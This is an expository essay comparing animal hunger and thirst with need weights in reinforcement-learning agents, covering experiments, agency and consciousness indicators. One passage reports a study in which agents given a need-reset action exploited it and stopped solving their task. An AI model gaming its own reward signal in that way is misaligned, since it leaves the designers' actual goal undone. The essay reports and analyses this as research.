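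Similar agents can prepare for needs that haven't arisen yet. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin in which a bell signals that the agent is about to get cold. The agent learns to shiver at the bell, which briefly pushes its temperature above the setpoint but reduces the total deviation once the cold arrives. A weight calculated from its present temperature would give it no reason to shiver. The review also describes extensions of the method to agents that learn from camera images and to real robots. In another variant, separate sub-agents each learn to serve one need and compete to choose the next action. This seems to work better than a single learner in complex environments.

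### A need that directs the senses

Hunger may also affect what an animal notices, which a weight on outcomes does not capture. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, gave an agent noisy readings of its hunger, thirst and suffocation, a fourth reading unrelated to any need, and a fixed budget for improving the readings. An agent that spread the budget evenly got each reading right 65% of the time. Another agent concentrated on whichever need it estimated to be most urgent, and got that reading right 90% of the time and the others about 57% of the time.

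Both agents used active inference, in which an agent chooses actions it expects to bring its observations closer to preferred ones, such as a full stomach. Across 11 small maps with food and water, the even-handed agent survived 19.9% of trials and the selective one 41.4%. A third agent concentrated on its least urgent need and did worse than both, so focusing on one need helps only if the agent picks the right one.

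Much of the benefit came from planning. When the agent could use the sharper reading to estimate its condition but not to evaluate its plans, about half of the advantage disappeared. The researchers hand-coded the rule for choosing the most urgent need. On the easier maps, where hunger was the main danger, an agent that always concentrated on hunger survived just as often as one that followed the rule. But when hunger and thirst took turns as the greater need, following the more urgent one raised survival by 23.5 percentage points.

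### Relief without the benefit

An agent rewarded for reducing drive can't earn more over one episode than the drive it started with, because any later relief only cancels an earlier rise. This limit ought to make the reward hard to abuse. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether the limit protects an agent that can relieve its needs directly.

The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. To help it learn, Metoyer gave it three needs that grew over time, which it could satisfy by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. The agent observed these needs and earned rewards for reducing them and for reaching the goal. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero without penalty. Agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset, but in only two with it. In a second environment, all 20 runs succeeded without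 the reset and none succeeded with it.

The agents with the reset weren't choosing the most rewarding behaviour. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 layouts, an agent that resets its needs once or twice and also reaches the goal can earn at least 1.46. Training did not find this better behaviour, and the agents' actions remained close to random. In one setting, agents with resettable needs solved the task in one of 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for agents with no needs. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in every run, but a penalty of 0.01 did not.

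Hunger is useful to animals because the things that relieve it usually also nourish the body. This link can break, as it did for the sodium-depleted mice that drank less when they had a salty taste in their mouths. Metoyer's agents have growing needs that they can observe and relieve through their own behavior, but these needs stop serving their purpose once they are easy to relieve. An agent with needs from within can therefore be worse off than one whose designer tells it what to do.

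### A second network that sets the weights

Liu and colleagues tested their weight-setting network mainly in a game on a grid of nine squares. The grid has a tree that holds one to four fruits and a box that holds one to three batteries. The agent starts with 6 points of energy and loses one with every action. A battery refills the agent's energy, while fruit earns achievement points but no energy. The game ends when the agent runs out of energy or asks for help.

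Training has two stages. In the first, the agent learns how to act under many different weights on achievement and energy, using Yang and colleagues' envelope Q-learning. The researchers then freeze this inner controller. In the second stage, an outer network receives the current situation, including the agent's energy and the number of batteries left, and chooses the weights at every step. The outer network receives a reward of 1 for each step the agent survives and none for fruit, and the researchers do not program it to favour energy when energy is low.

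The researchers compared the result with fixed weights, two handwritten rules and a network that learned to survive without using weights. They averaged over 200,000 games:

| How the agent chooses what to do | Steps survived | Fruits collected | Games in which it asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training on survival, no weights | 16.00 | 0.09 | 3% |
| Weights from the outer network | 14.97 | 1.37 | 64% |
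| Battery rule: all weight on energy while any battery remains, then all on achievement | 14.53 | 1.24 | 100% |
| Best fixed weights, 0.5 and 0.5 | 12.88 | 1.75 | 100% |
| Energy rule: 0.9 on energy when the agent has 3 points or fewer, otherwise 0.1 | 11.81 | 1.47 | 90% |

Changing the weights during the game clearly helps, as the learned weights add about two steps over the best fixed ones. But the battery rule, which anyone could have written after watching a few games, achieves 79% of that gain. The outer network improves on the rule by only 0.44 steps, or 3%. With so many games, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance for the networks tested, but another training run might give a different result.

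The energy rule is the most like hunger, since its weight on energy rises when energy is low. It did worse than eight of the eleven fixed settings, probably because it reacts too late. The battery box can be four moves away, but an agent with 3 points of energy can only reach a box within two moves. A higher threshold might have worked better, but the researchers tested only this one.

### When the weights switch

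In a sample of 1,000 games, the outer network put nearly all the weight on energy in more than half of the situations it met. It put nearly all the weight on achievement in about 18%, and in 93% of those no batteries were left. In one example game, the weights favoured energy for about five steps, moved to 0.27 for achievement and 0.73 for energy just before the agent collected a battery, and then switched to achievement. They moved back towards energy as the agent's energy ran low again.

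An animal with no food in reach stays hungry, but this agent's weight on energy tends to fall once there are no batteries to collect. This is probably because the agent can ask for help, which ends the game. Every action uses energy, so an inner controller with a heavy weight on energy tends to ask for help once the batteries are gone, while a weight on achievement keeps it playing. The outer network gets no reward for fruit, so it probably uses the achievement weight to stop the agent from quitting. The weight on energy reflects how useful that weight is for survival at that point, and it can be low when the agent's need for energy is high.

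Liu and colleagues also report that the weights persist. Stretches with nearly all the weight on energy last three steps on average, and those with nearly all the weight on achievement last about two and a half. Unlike the long runs seen in hungry and thirsty mice, these stretches don't depend on a tendency to continue. The outer network has no memory, so it outputs similar weights from one step to the next only because the situation has changed little.

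This agent's learned weights depend on its condition and can change before trouble arrives, as in the case of the shivering agent. However, this agent has no setpoint to defend, and its interest in fruit doesn't fade as it picks more. The researchers still chose survival as the goal, and they chose achievement and energy as the things to weigh. The outer network sets when each of these counts, so the researchers did not have to specify that for every situation in the game.

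### Why direct training does better

Direct training keeps the agent alive for about one step longer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the inner controller's repertoire. For a finite set of situations and actions, their upper bound on the loss is

loss ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × ε × V*

Here V* is the highest value that any policy can achieve, and the loss is how far the best policy available to the outer network falls short of it. (The full formula has another factor for the environment's transition probabilities, but it always equals 1.) The error ε measures how imperfectly the inner controller's repertoire can reproduce the ideal policy. It is the sum of the differences between the ideal action probabilities and those of the closest mixture the repertoire allows, in the situation where that sum is largest. If the ideal policy always goes left and the closest mixture goes left 90%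 of the time, the error is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

The bound is of little use unless the repertoire matches the ideal policy exactly. The inner controller always picks a single action for given weights, and a problem of this kind always has an ideal policy that does the same. The error in a situation is therefore 0 if the repertoire contains the ideal action and 2, the largest possible value, if it doesn't. With γ = 0.9, an error of 2 gives a bound of 18 times V* on the loss, although an agent that earns 1 for each step of survival can't lose more than V*.

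So the theorem shows where a loss could come from, but it can't predict the missing step. Liu and colleagues didn't measure ε, and they left testing whether a richer repertoire narrows the gap to future work. The outer network may also have failed to find the best weights available. The gap was similar in a more complicated version of the game, with a danger zone and a third goal of safety, where the agent survived 14.81 steps with learned weights and 16.26 with direct training.

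Direct training is therefore the better choice if survival is all that matters. The agent with learned weights collects far more fruit, which Liu and colleagues count in its favour, but it does so because its inner controller already seeks fruit. A designer who wanted both survival and fruit could have put both in the outer reward.

### Weights from recent history

Cao and colleagues give the weight-setting network a memory in the form of a short history of recent situations, which can include the agent's own energy and the time left before a deadline. The network uses this history to produce a range of plausible weights. The agent draws several candidates from the range and chooses the one with the best expected outcome. In a queue for food, in mazes and in simulated control tasks, this agent adapted to changed conditions better than agents with fixed weights.

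Choosing weights this way can conflict with what the agent needs. Suppose it expects 8 units of food and 2 of water, and must choose between the weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The first pair scores 6.8 and the second 3.2, so the agent chooses to value food more. A thirsty animal in the same situation would care most about the scarce water. Cao and colleagues deliberately discourage their agent from caring about goals that are currently out of reach. This is sensible for someone revising their plans, but thirst persists when water is unavailable.

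*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to teams, with a controller that sets each agent's weights at every step from a running summary of what that agent has observed. In such designs, the weights can vary from moment to moment, but the rule that produces them comes from training. The review *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) found no agent that had been shown to keep revising its trade-offs between goals, between present and future, and between risk and safety throughout one continuing life. Animals, by contrast, keep learning how much a food is worth to them when they are hungry or full, as Balleine's rats did when they first ate the pellets on a full stomach.

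## Does the source of the weights matter, and is the result flexibility?

A user can set a weight-conditioned agent's priorities, whereas a rat's thirst depends on the state of its blood. This makes a weight only partly unlike a need, because hunger can also start outside the animal. When an experimenter switches on hunger in mice, they still go to the food.

### Why an external weight seems not to be a need

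Suppose a user gives an agent a water weight of 0.8. The agent has no setpoint, because no amount of water is enough for it. The weight is 0.8 whether the agent has collected no water or a tankful, so it carries no information about the agent, and it doesn't change when the agent finds water. According to the argument from source, a number that lacks all three properties is an instruction and not a need.

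Regulated variables have all three. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), the agent's internal state drifts when the agent does nothing, and its actions move that state towards or away from the setpoint. The agents in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) have several internal levels, which stand for quantities such as water and glucose. An agent can restore one level by staying where that resource is plentiful, but its other levels keep falling in the meantime, which makes those needs more urgent.

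Real hunger doesn't always fit this description. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, imagines an organism that is always hungry and eats as constantly as it breathes. Its hunger still makes it eat, even though eating never makes it less hungry. Hunger can also fail to match the body's needs. Some drugs for diabetes and psychosis cause hunger as a side effect, along with the release of ghrelin, a hormone that normally signals hunger. Matthen and the clinicians who treat such patients count this as real hunger. Even ordinary hunger often comes before any shortage, for example at a regular mealtime, much as an animal curls up in cold air before its temperature drops.

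The mice with drug-activated hunger neurons are a more direct test. The hunger signal motivated them to work for food even though their bodies weren't short of energy and someone else controlled the signal.

But the drug acted on neurons that normally respond to the mouse's own condition, and most externally weighted agents have no signal that tracks their condition. The experiment therefore shows that a need signal can work when its immediate cause is outside the animal, but not that a signal is a need if it has never had anything to do with the agent's condition.

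Matthen's definition of hunger is stricter than the mouse experiment might suggest. The desire to eat has to come from hormonal action that matches the action of the body's appetite system, so a desire to eat out of boredom isn't hunger. (Matthen allows that physiologists may later replace the hormones with some other signature.) By this standard, no number in a computer is hunger, even if the agent regulates it perfectly. The definition distinguishes hunger from an animal's other reasons for eating, but we can't use it to judge which artificial agents come closest to having needs.

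### What a signal does, what it is for and what changes it

A higher food weight and more active hunger neurons both make an agent more likely to go for food, so the source of the signal doesn't matter at the moment of choice. The two signals differ in their purpose and in what happens to them afterwards.

Many philosophers of biology hold that the function of a body part is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argues that learning can also create functions, and that a particular kind of learning creates goals. In this kind, the system learns to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later. A reinforcement-learning agent that picks up a key because keys have led to rewards behind doors meets this condition. A thermostat doesn't, because its designer built in the response to cold. An image classifier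 doesn't either, because its answers have no effect on which picture it sees next.

On this account, an agent whose weights are set externally can have goals. Training strengthened the actions that led to food when food had a high weight, and this history explains why the agent now heads for food when the weight is high. Butlin also counts a system as an agent after its designers have switched off its learning, because past learning still explains its behaviour. The argument is the same whether the weight comes from a user or from a simulated stomach.

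The user's wishes, however, explain why the agent has a water weight of 0.8 today. No history of success explains that value, because the training program drew weights at random. De las Heras Molins and colleagues describe the weights as a symbolic interface between what a user wants and what the agent does. A badly chosen weight therefore misrepresents the user's wishes, as with the lorry that crawled along an empty road to save energy, whereas drug-induced hunger misrepresents the state of the mouse's body.

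The weight-setter that Liu and colleagues trained falls between these cases. Training kept the weights that made the agent survive longer, which they compare to how natural selection shaped emotions. By Butlin's standard, the weights would then have the function of prolonging survival, even though the researchers chose that goal.

A drawback of basing agency on a system's history is that two systems can behave identically while only one counts as an agent. Suppose an engineer records everything a weight-conditioned agent would do and trains a second network to copy it by supervised learning, in which the network receives the correct answer for each input. The copy does the same thing as the original in every situation and under every weight vector. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because the process that produced it was never sensitive to the later benefits of an action. Butlin also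 accepts that an exact replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. Anyone who thinks that only a system's present workings matter will reject both conclusions, and no test of behaviour could settle the dispute.

Weights can be regulated by an agent's behavior without serving the agent's own purposes. In the two-region task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the weights changed in response to what the agent did, but the designer chose the required shares of time, and the agent had no use for them. If a person had set the same weights by hand, the network would have acted the same way at that moment.

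### A robot that guards a number it doesn't need

Adding regulation doesn't guarantee that the agent has anything at stake. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023) describes a system that works to keep an "energy measure" from dropping too low. An outside operator supplies the system's energy no matter what the system does, so the system would persist even if the measure fell to zero.

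Imagine two cleaning robots that run the same program. Each has a charge reading that falls by 1 every minute and rises at a charging dock, and each heads for the dock when the reading reaches 20. In one robot, the reading comes from the battery, and the robot stops working at zero. In the other, the reading is a software counter, and a cable supplies the power. As long as both reach the dock in time, they receive the same readings and make the same movements.

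The robot on the cable passes all three tests in the argument from source, because its reading has a target range, reflects its recent conduct and changes when it docks. Yet the robot doesn't need to dock. If a need is something an agent comes to harm without, then having a regulated variable isn't enough to give an agent a need.

This applies to most of the simulated agents with needs of their own. Unmet needs did not harm the agent in the four rooms, and the four-legged animal's death was only the researchers' program ending the run.

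Several scientists and philosophers think that real self-maintenance matters a great deal. They write mainly about consciousness, but their arguments also bear on what a system needs in order to have concerns of its own. Butlin and colleagues quote the philosopher Evan Thompson, who holds that a living thing's organisation continually produces itself, and that this gives the living thing an identity and a point of view. Such systems, Thompson writes, are "not transducers or functions for converting input instructions into output products". A weight-conditioned policy is a function of exactly that kind. The battery robot would probably not satisfy Thompson either, because it recharges itself but doesn't make or repair its parts.

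*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by Seth, argues that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and that life need not be based on carbon. Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. Some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, require particular material properties. A counter that falls every minute and rises at a dock can represent a metabolism without digesting anything.

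According to Butlin and colleagues, Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that self-maintenance depends on how molecules behave in water at the nanometre scale, where constant random motion supplies activity that metabolism can harness. An artificial system would then resemble an organism only coarsely, which he thinks isn't enough for consciousness. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio also suggest that self-maintenance may depend on what a system is made of. On these views, most of the difference between the robot and an organism would remain even if the robot had a real battery.

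Computational functionalists disagree, because they hold that performing the right computations is sufficient for consciousness. The two robots perform the same computations, so on this view a battery can't give one of them an experience that the other lacks. Butlin and colleagues, who adopt functionalism as a working hypothesis, therefore describe agency "narrowly", without reference to outside conditions. They ask whether a system selects its actions in a way suited to pursuing goals through its environment, regardless of whether those actions really affect that environment.

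One could describe self-maintenance in the same way, as tracking certain internal states and acting to regulate them. The robot on the cable would then qualify. Butlin and colleagues consider this possible but leave it off their list of indicators because it goes against the spirit of theories that centre on actually staying alive. They accept that self-maintenance gives a system an extra reason to model its own condition, but they see no clear reason to treat action that serves self-maintenance differently from action directed at outside goals.

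Functionalism is a claim about the two robots' mental states, though, and systems in the same mental state can have different needs. A mouse with drug-activated neurons may be as hungry as a starved one without being short of food. The argument from source is therefore sound if it concerns what the agent needs, but much weaker if it concerns motivation, because a false or externally controlled signal can motivate just as well.

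### Is a weight only a longer input?

A different objection applies even if the weight comes from a real battery. A trained policy π(a|s,w) is one fixed function. Joining the situation and the weights into a single input x = (s, w) turns it into π(a|x), which has the form of any ordinary policy. On this view, changing the weights only gives a fixed rule a different input, so it doesn't make the agent flexible.

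A lamp could replace the weights at the fork. The agent would learn to turn left for food when the lamp is red and right for water when it is blue. These are the same two turns that weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) produce there, yet few people would say that the lamp changes the agent's priorities.

The lamp indicates which way to turn at one fork, while a food weight of 0.8 affects every choice between food and water, and its effect depends on how much of each is available. The rule for using the weight therefore covers more situations, but it is still a fixed rule.

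The best reply is that the objection would also apply to rats. Over a few minutes in which a rat learns nothing important, its response to hunger may also be a fixed function, since the same rat in the same situation with the same hunger tends to do the same thing. Liu and colleagues compare the frozen controller in their own design to an innate emotional pathway, with automatic responses and little flexibility.

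A weight-conditioned agent selects among fixed behaviours, but Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) show in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* that the same is true of every agent. They define an agent as a function that takes everything that has happened to it so far and gives a probability for each possible action. An agent that never stops learning is also a fixed function in this sense, because its learning rule determines how its history affects its behaviour. They also prove that any agent's behaviour amounts to switching between members of some set of other agents, and that there are infinitely many such sets for each agent.

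Whether the switching ever stops can differ, but that too depends on which behaviour patterns are in the set. Suppose the set contains only "always turn left" and "always turn right". If a user keeps changing the weights, the agent at the fork keeps switching between the two patterns. If the set includes the trained network itself, with the weights among its inputs, the agent follows that one pattern from the start and never switches. Whether a change of weights changes the agent's behaviour pattern or continues it therefore depends on what we count as one pattern.

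However, the theorem can't show that rats and networks work the same way. Abel and colleagues say only that an agent behaves as if it were searching through a set, which leaves open what happens inside the agent.

### What incentive learning adds

Incentive learning offers a counterargument. In the thirst experiment of Lopez and colleagues, two groups of sated rats faced the same lever, but a few earlier drinks had changed how being sated affected their pressing. Two copies of a frozen network without memory would act alike given the same situation and weights, whatever had happened to them before.

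Later experience can change how the rat responds to thirst, but it can't change how the frozen network responds to the weights it is given. A defender of the reply could add the rat's history to the input and correctly call the rat a fixed function again, but this practical difference would remain.

*incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes a similar case in the writer's own children. After a missed meal, they get grumpy rather than hungry, and their first bite shocks them, even though they have had many years to learn what food is worth on an empty stomach. Having to learn what a need means can therefore make an animal slower to respond to it, as well as more adaptable later.

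Philosophers disagree about what this implies for hunger. In *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin (2017) uses incentive learning to distinguish desires from basic drives such as the drive for food. Matthen summarises the view as holding that hunger acts less directly than a desire, by changing which outcomes the animal finds rewarding. The lecture slides *preference aversion* conclude from Balleine's experiments that an animal can hunger for a food without desiring it, and vice versa.

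Matthen holds that hunger is itself a desire to eat. In this view, a desire motivates action just by being present, and it also makes its satisfaction rewarding, so the animal learns what to do the next time it has that desire. For example, a hungry person who finds good food on an unfamiliar street is likely to go back there when hungry again. Balleine's experiments with rats offer some support to both Matthen and Butlin. Hunger directly affected how often the rats opened the food flap, as Matthen would expect, but it often did not directly affect how often they pressed the lever, as Butlin would expect.

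A weight plays these two roles at different times, whereas an animal's hunger plays both throughout its life. During training, the weight determines how rewarding food is, and the agent learns what to do under that weight. This fits both Butlin's account of hunger and the learning half of Matthen's account of desire. Once learning stops, the weight can only prompt behaviour the agent already has.

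The charge of mere selection is also weaker against agents that plan. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that a system that searches ahead using a model of its environment can act for reasons. Suppose an agent has a map showing where food and water are, and someone blocks the road to the water. If the map includes the block, an agent with a high water weight can use the map to find a route it has never taken. Its planning procedure is still a fixed function, but nobody had to train that route into it.

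### Four kinds of flexibility

Much of the disagreement comes from using "flexibility" for four abilities: responding to changed weights, coping with weights the agent has never had before, changing one's own priorities as needs change, and acquiring new goals. Butlin and colleagues report that supporters of one theory of animal consciousness separate the last two, distinguishing preferences that shift with an animal's bodily condition from learning to value something new by association.

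In the table, a change of need counts as equivalent to a change of weights for animals and for agents that take their needs as input.

| Ability | Agents with external weights | Agents with regulated needs | Agents with a learned weight-setter | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to changed weights | Yes, but some goals respond weakly or in the wrong direction | Yes | Yes | Yes, though sometimes only after a taste |
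| Coping with unfamiliar weights | Yes, between practised values; untested beyond them | One success, with a higher ceiling on needs than in training | Not tested | Yes for salt shortage; often not for lever pressing |
| Changing their own priorities as needs change | No | Yes | Yes, but the weights don't always follow need | Yes |
| Acquiring new goals | No new final goals | No new final goals | No new final goals | Yes, clearest in people |

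The columns aren't ordered from less to more flexible. An externally weighted agent can turn towards water as soon as its user changes a weight, while a rat may keep pressing a lever for a drink it no longer wants. But the agent can't detect when it has collected enough water.

The last row depends on what counts as a new goal. As Butlin and colleagues point out, even very simple agents can usually learn to value a new stimulus or repeat a new action that pays off. Any of the artificial agents could learn during training to seek a key because it opens the door to food, but the key would only be a new means of getting food. The agents in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* can keep finding such means while their needs rise and fall, because they learn throughout a single run of 30,000 steps. But their designers chose the needs and setpoints,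 which never change. Likewise, an agent with weights for food and water can't come to value shelter as an end in itself unless someone adds a third reward and trains it again.

People also seem able to set goals beyond their bodily needs. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield describe a "reward paradox". A researcher writes the reward function for an artificial agent, but nature doesn't provide one for an animal, which has to work out for itself what an apple is worth. To resolve this, they extend homeostatic reinforcement learning beyond the body, suggesting that people form setpoints for things such as financial stability, moral worth and health, and experience progress towards them as rewarding. A student who decides to become a lawyer then values studying because it brings that goal closer.

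Evidence for setpoints of this kind includes a study of taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. An agent with a constant positive weight on money and no other goals would have kept driving. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that the account doesn't cover everything. Animals go on eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink saccharin water, which has no nutritional value. A constant weight on sweetness might describe the saccharin case better than a setpoint does.

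An experiment by Juechems and colleagues shows that people's priorities can shift with what they already have, even when an experimenter sets the goal. Participants chose between offers of lions and elephants for a virtual zoo, and on each trial they earned the lower of their two totals. With 2 lions and 6 elephants, a participant earned 2 units. Three more lions would raise this to 5, whereas three more elephants would add nothing. Participants' choices depended about equally on the size of the offers and on which animal they were short of. The researchers note as a limitation that both animals ultimately stood for money, so the two goals weren't fully separate.

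Juechems and Summerfield admit that they don't know how the setpoints arise. The body's setpoints for food and water are probably innate, but the wish to climb a mountain isn't. If reward consists of getting closer to a goal, it would be circular to say that people choose their goals for the reward. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals start as means to simpler ones and that others come from friends or advertising, and they think the process is partly arbitrary. Many people would fail a test that required them to be the original source of their goals, so it would be unfair to apply that test to an artificial agent. A fairer test is whether the agent can take up new final goals after its designers have finished with it. None of the artificial agents in the table has done that.

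## What the comparison implies for judging consciousness

An agent that changes course when its priorities change seems to have one of the features that Butlin and colleagues use to judge whether an AI system might be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Whether a weight-conditioned policy has this feature depends on how one reads the phrase "flexible responsiveness to competing goals" in their list of indicators.

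### The agency indicator

Butlin and colleagues distrust behavioural tests because developers can train a system to act like a person while it works very differently inside. They instead check the system for indicators, which are functions similar to those that scientific theories link to consciousness in humans. Four of their fourteen indicators come from global workspace theory, which links consciousness to a store of limited capacity that makes its contents available to many specialised systems at once. A system with more indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but how much better depends on the strength of the evidence for each theory and on whether the right computations are enough for consciousness at all.

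*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), a journal article on the same method, also uses the indicators to adjust confidence that a system is conscious, not to decide whether it is. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?*, a critique of the method, questions whether anyone is in a position to judge that a particular AI system is conscious.

The agency indicator, AE-1, has two parts. The first is "learning from feedback and selecting outputs so as to pursue goals". Butlin and colleagues think reinforcement learning is arguably enough for this, so nearly every trained agent discussed so far meets it. The second is responding flexibly to competing goals, which they think raises the probability of consciousness further.

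Butlin and colleagues see better reasons to connect consciousness with responding to changing needs than with learning new goals. An animal that weighs hunger against thirst may need a central system that combines information from several sources about what is valuable to it now. The animal must also compare things as different as food and water, and some researchers think conscious pleasure and displeasure provide the scale for comparing them.

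These reasons concern the machinery behind the flexibility, and an artificial agent might be flexible in the same way with quite different machinery.

Butlin and colleagues also considered a more demanding indicator, intentional agency, but left it out of AE-1 because another indicator on their list already covers it. An agent with intentional agency combines what it believes about the world with what it wants, as Lopez and colleagues' rats did with the lever and the chain. An agent can therefore meet AE-1 without combining beliefs and wants in this way.

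### Is a weighted sum a common currency?

The idea that pleasure provides the scale comes from the physiologist Michel Cabanac, and Butlin and colleagues also credit the philosopher Peter Carruthers. Brown and Birch describe the experiments behind the idea in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (2025). When rats had to cross a cold tunnel to reach food, they ate larger meals and made fewer trips. Balasko and Cabanac later let thirsty rats cross a tunnel to a sweetened liquid, and varied the tunnel's temperature and the amount of sweetener. Each step up in warmth or sweetness made the rats drink a little more. The results formed a smooth surface relating drinking to temperature and sweetness, which predicted how much a rat would drink under a new combination.

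Cabanac proposed that the cold felt bad, the sweetness felt good, and the rats kept drinking as long as the experience felt good on balance. As further support, Cabanac and colleagues cited evidence that some kinds of brain stimulation stay rewarding however much an animal receives. That would make sense if the brain had a general reward signal, separate from the satisfaction of any one need.

A program without feelings could produce a smooth surface too. Suppose it scores x units of drink at s√x, where s is the sweetness, and subtracts c for each unit because of the cold. Its total score is highest at (s/2c)² units. With s = 4 and c = 1, that is 4 units. Raising s to 6 makes it 9, and raising c to 2 instead makes it 1. The formula gives an amount for every combination of sweetness and cold, including ones the program has never been given. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) argue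 more generally, in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, that Cabanac's proposal offers an explanation of how animals choose by value but doesn't show that every such choice involves conscious pleasure.

A weighted sum is a common currency in the plain sense that it puts everything on a single scale, and the weights are its exchange rates. With weights of 0.8 for food and 0.2 for water, one unit of food is worth four of water. Amitai Shenhav of UC Berkeley argues that an agent with many values needs a single code like this. According to *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, Hadi's (2026) summary of a talk, he reasons that if several separate objectives ran side by side, something would usually have to arbitrate between them, and one would then have to explain how the arbitrator decides. Shenhav concludes that there is one code and that it consists of affect,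 or how good or bad the agent expects to feel.

A weight-conditioned agent has the single code, but that doesn't show it has the affect. If its weights are external, it also has an arbitrator, the person who sets them.

*Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* describes valence, the goodness or badness of an experience, as a common currency for decisions based on affect. The claim covers only those decisions, and it is unclear whether an artificial agent's decisions are based on affect.

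The agent's scores also lack a natural zero. At the fork, left scores 6.8 and right scores 4.2. If we subtract 10 from both, the agent still goes left, because −3.2 is higher than −5.8. Its choice doesn't depend on whether left is good or merely less bad, but a mild pleasure and a mild pain feel very different to a person. Cabanac's rats pose the same problem, because a rat that stops drinking shows only that stopping has become the better option. We need evidence other than choices to tell whether an animal feels good, bad or nothing.

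Some critics doubt that feelings work as a currency even in people. Brown, in a commentary on the evidence for sentience in crabs and related animals, suggests that pain captures attention, making it harder to weigh one need against another. Brown and Birch cite experiments in which people in pain did worse at telling high tones from low ones and at keeping track of a series of letters. People in pain also take more risks and give too much weight to stopping their current pain, even compared with avoiding later pain. Someone choosing between medical treatments may well choose better by relying on a scan than by deciding while in pain.

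One could reply that animals have an older way of deciding, in which feelings drive behavior without deliberation. Pain could then settle a conflict between needs even while disrupting careful thought. But if pain does this by capturing attention, a weighted sum is a poor model of it. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the less important goal still contributes to every score, while an animal whose attention is captured may stop considering that goal.

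### Hot feeders and copper barriers

Brown and Birch don't treat every trade-off as a sign of feeling. A parasitoid wasp must decide when to stop laying eggs in one patch of caterpillars and look for another, and some species seem to follow a fixed rule based on how many hosts they have met. In a motivational trade-off, by contrast, the animal represents its options and balances them as it chooses.

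Bumblebees are one of the better insect examples. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested 41 bees with two kinds of feeder, marked by different colours. One kind always held a 40% sugar solution, and the other held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. After a first round with all the feeders at room temperature, the researchers heated the first kind to 55 °C. When both kinds held 40%, heating reduced the first kind's share of feeding from 50% to 30%. The weaker the solution in the cool feeders, the more the bees fed at the hot ones. The effect went in the expected direction, though the evidence for it was modest (p = 0.039 for the difference between the heated and unheated rounds).

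The bees seem to have decided from memory. They landed on feeders without feeding an average of 2.45 times on their first trip and 1.09 times on their last, so they had learned to use colour or position instead of sampling each feeder. Brown and Birch describe a follow-up in which ten bees kept to the same pattern when the feeders were empty. The bees therefore chose before they tasted the sugar or felt the heat, so they were not directly comparing the two sensations.

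A weighted sum of remembered values could still explain the bees' choices. If heat lowers a feeder's value by as much as 15 percentage points of sugar, a hot 40% feeder is worth the same as a cool 25% one. A bee would then choose it over a cool feeder with 10% or 20% sugar, but not over one with 30% or 40%. The bees' actual choices changed more gradually, but some randomness in choosing would account for that.

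The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* faces a similar choice with only 302 neurons. In *Intestine-to-neuronal signaling alters risk-taking behaviors in food-deprived Caenorhabditis elegans* (2022), Matty, Lau and colleagues put a strip of toxic copper between worms and a drop of diacetyl, a chemical whose smell usually signals food. About 20% of well-fed worms crossed the strip. More crossed after two hours without food, and the effect peaked at three hours. The worms returned to normal after three hours back on food.

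In this experiment, hunger acted more like a lower weight on one repellent, copper, than like a higher weight on food. Hungry worms were less sensitive to copper than well-fed ones, and they crossed it more readily even when there was no smell of food on the other side. When there was no copper, they were generally no more attracted to the food smell, diacetyl, than well-fed worms were. Hunger made no clear difference when the barrier was salt or quinine.

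Worms adjust differently at a barrier that threatens to dry them out. In *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans*, Ghosh, Sanders and Hong (2016) found that one interneuron, a neuron that links other neurons, controls the decision whether to cross by strengthening the response of the cells that detect the danger. According to Brown and Birch, hunger seems to work by weakening this feedback.

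*Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports an adjustment on the food side. Fasting causes one type of neuron to produce a receptor for diacetyl that the researchers could not detect there in well-fed worms. A moderate amount of the receptor makes the worm take the risk. A gut infection raises the amount further, and the worm becomes as cautious as if it had eaten. The researchers produced the same caution in uninfected fasting worms by giving them extra copies of the receptor's gene.

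Hunger and infection therefore act on the same quantity, and the worm's choice depends on its level. One could call this a very thin common currency, but Brown and Birch find no evidence that the worm represents its own condition or the food. Its nervous system adds up signals for going forward and for turning back, in some cases with only three neurons, and hunger changes the strength of some of those signals. Sinmez and colleagues describe an analysis of worm neurons that could help identify which chemical the worm had met. The analysis found no shared pattern separating attractive chemicals from repellent ones, although the method could have missed one.

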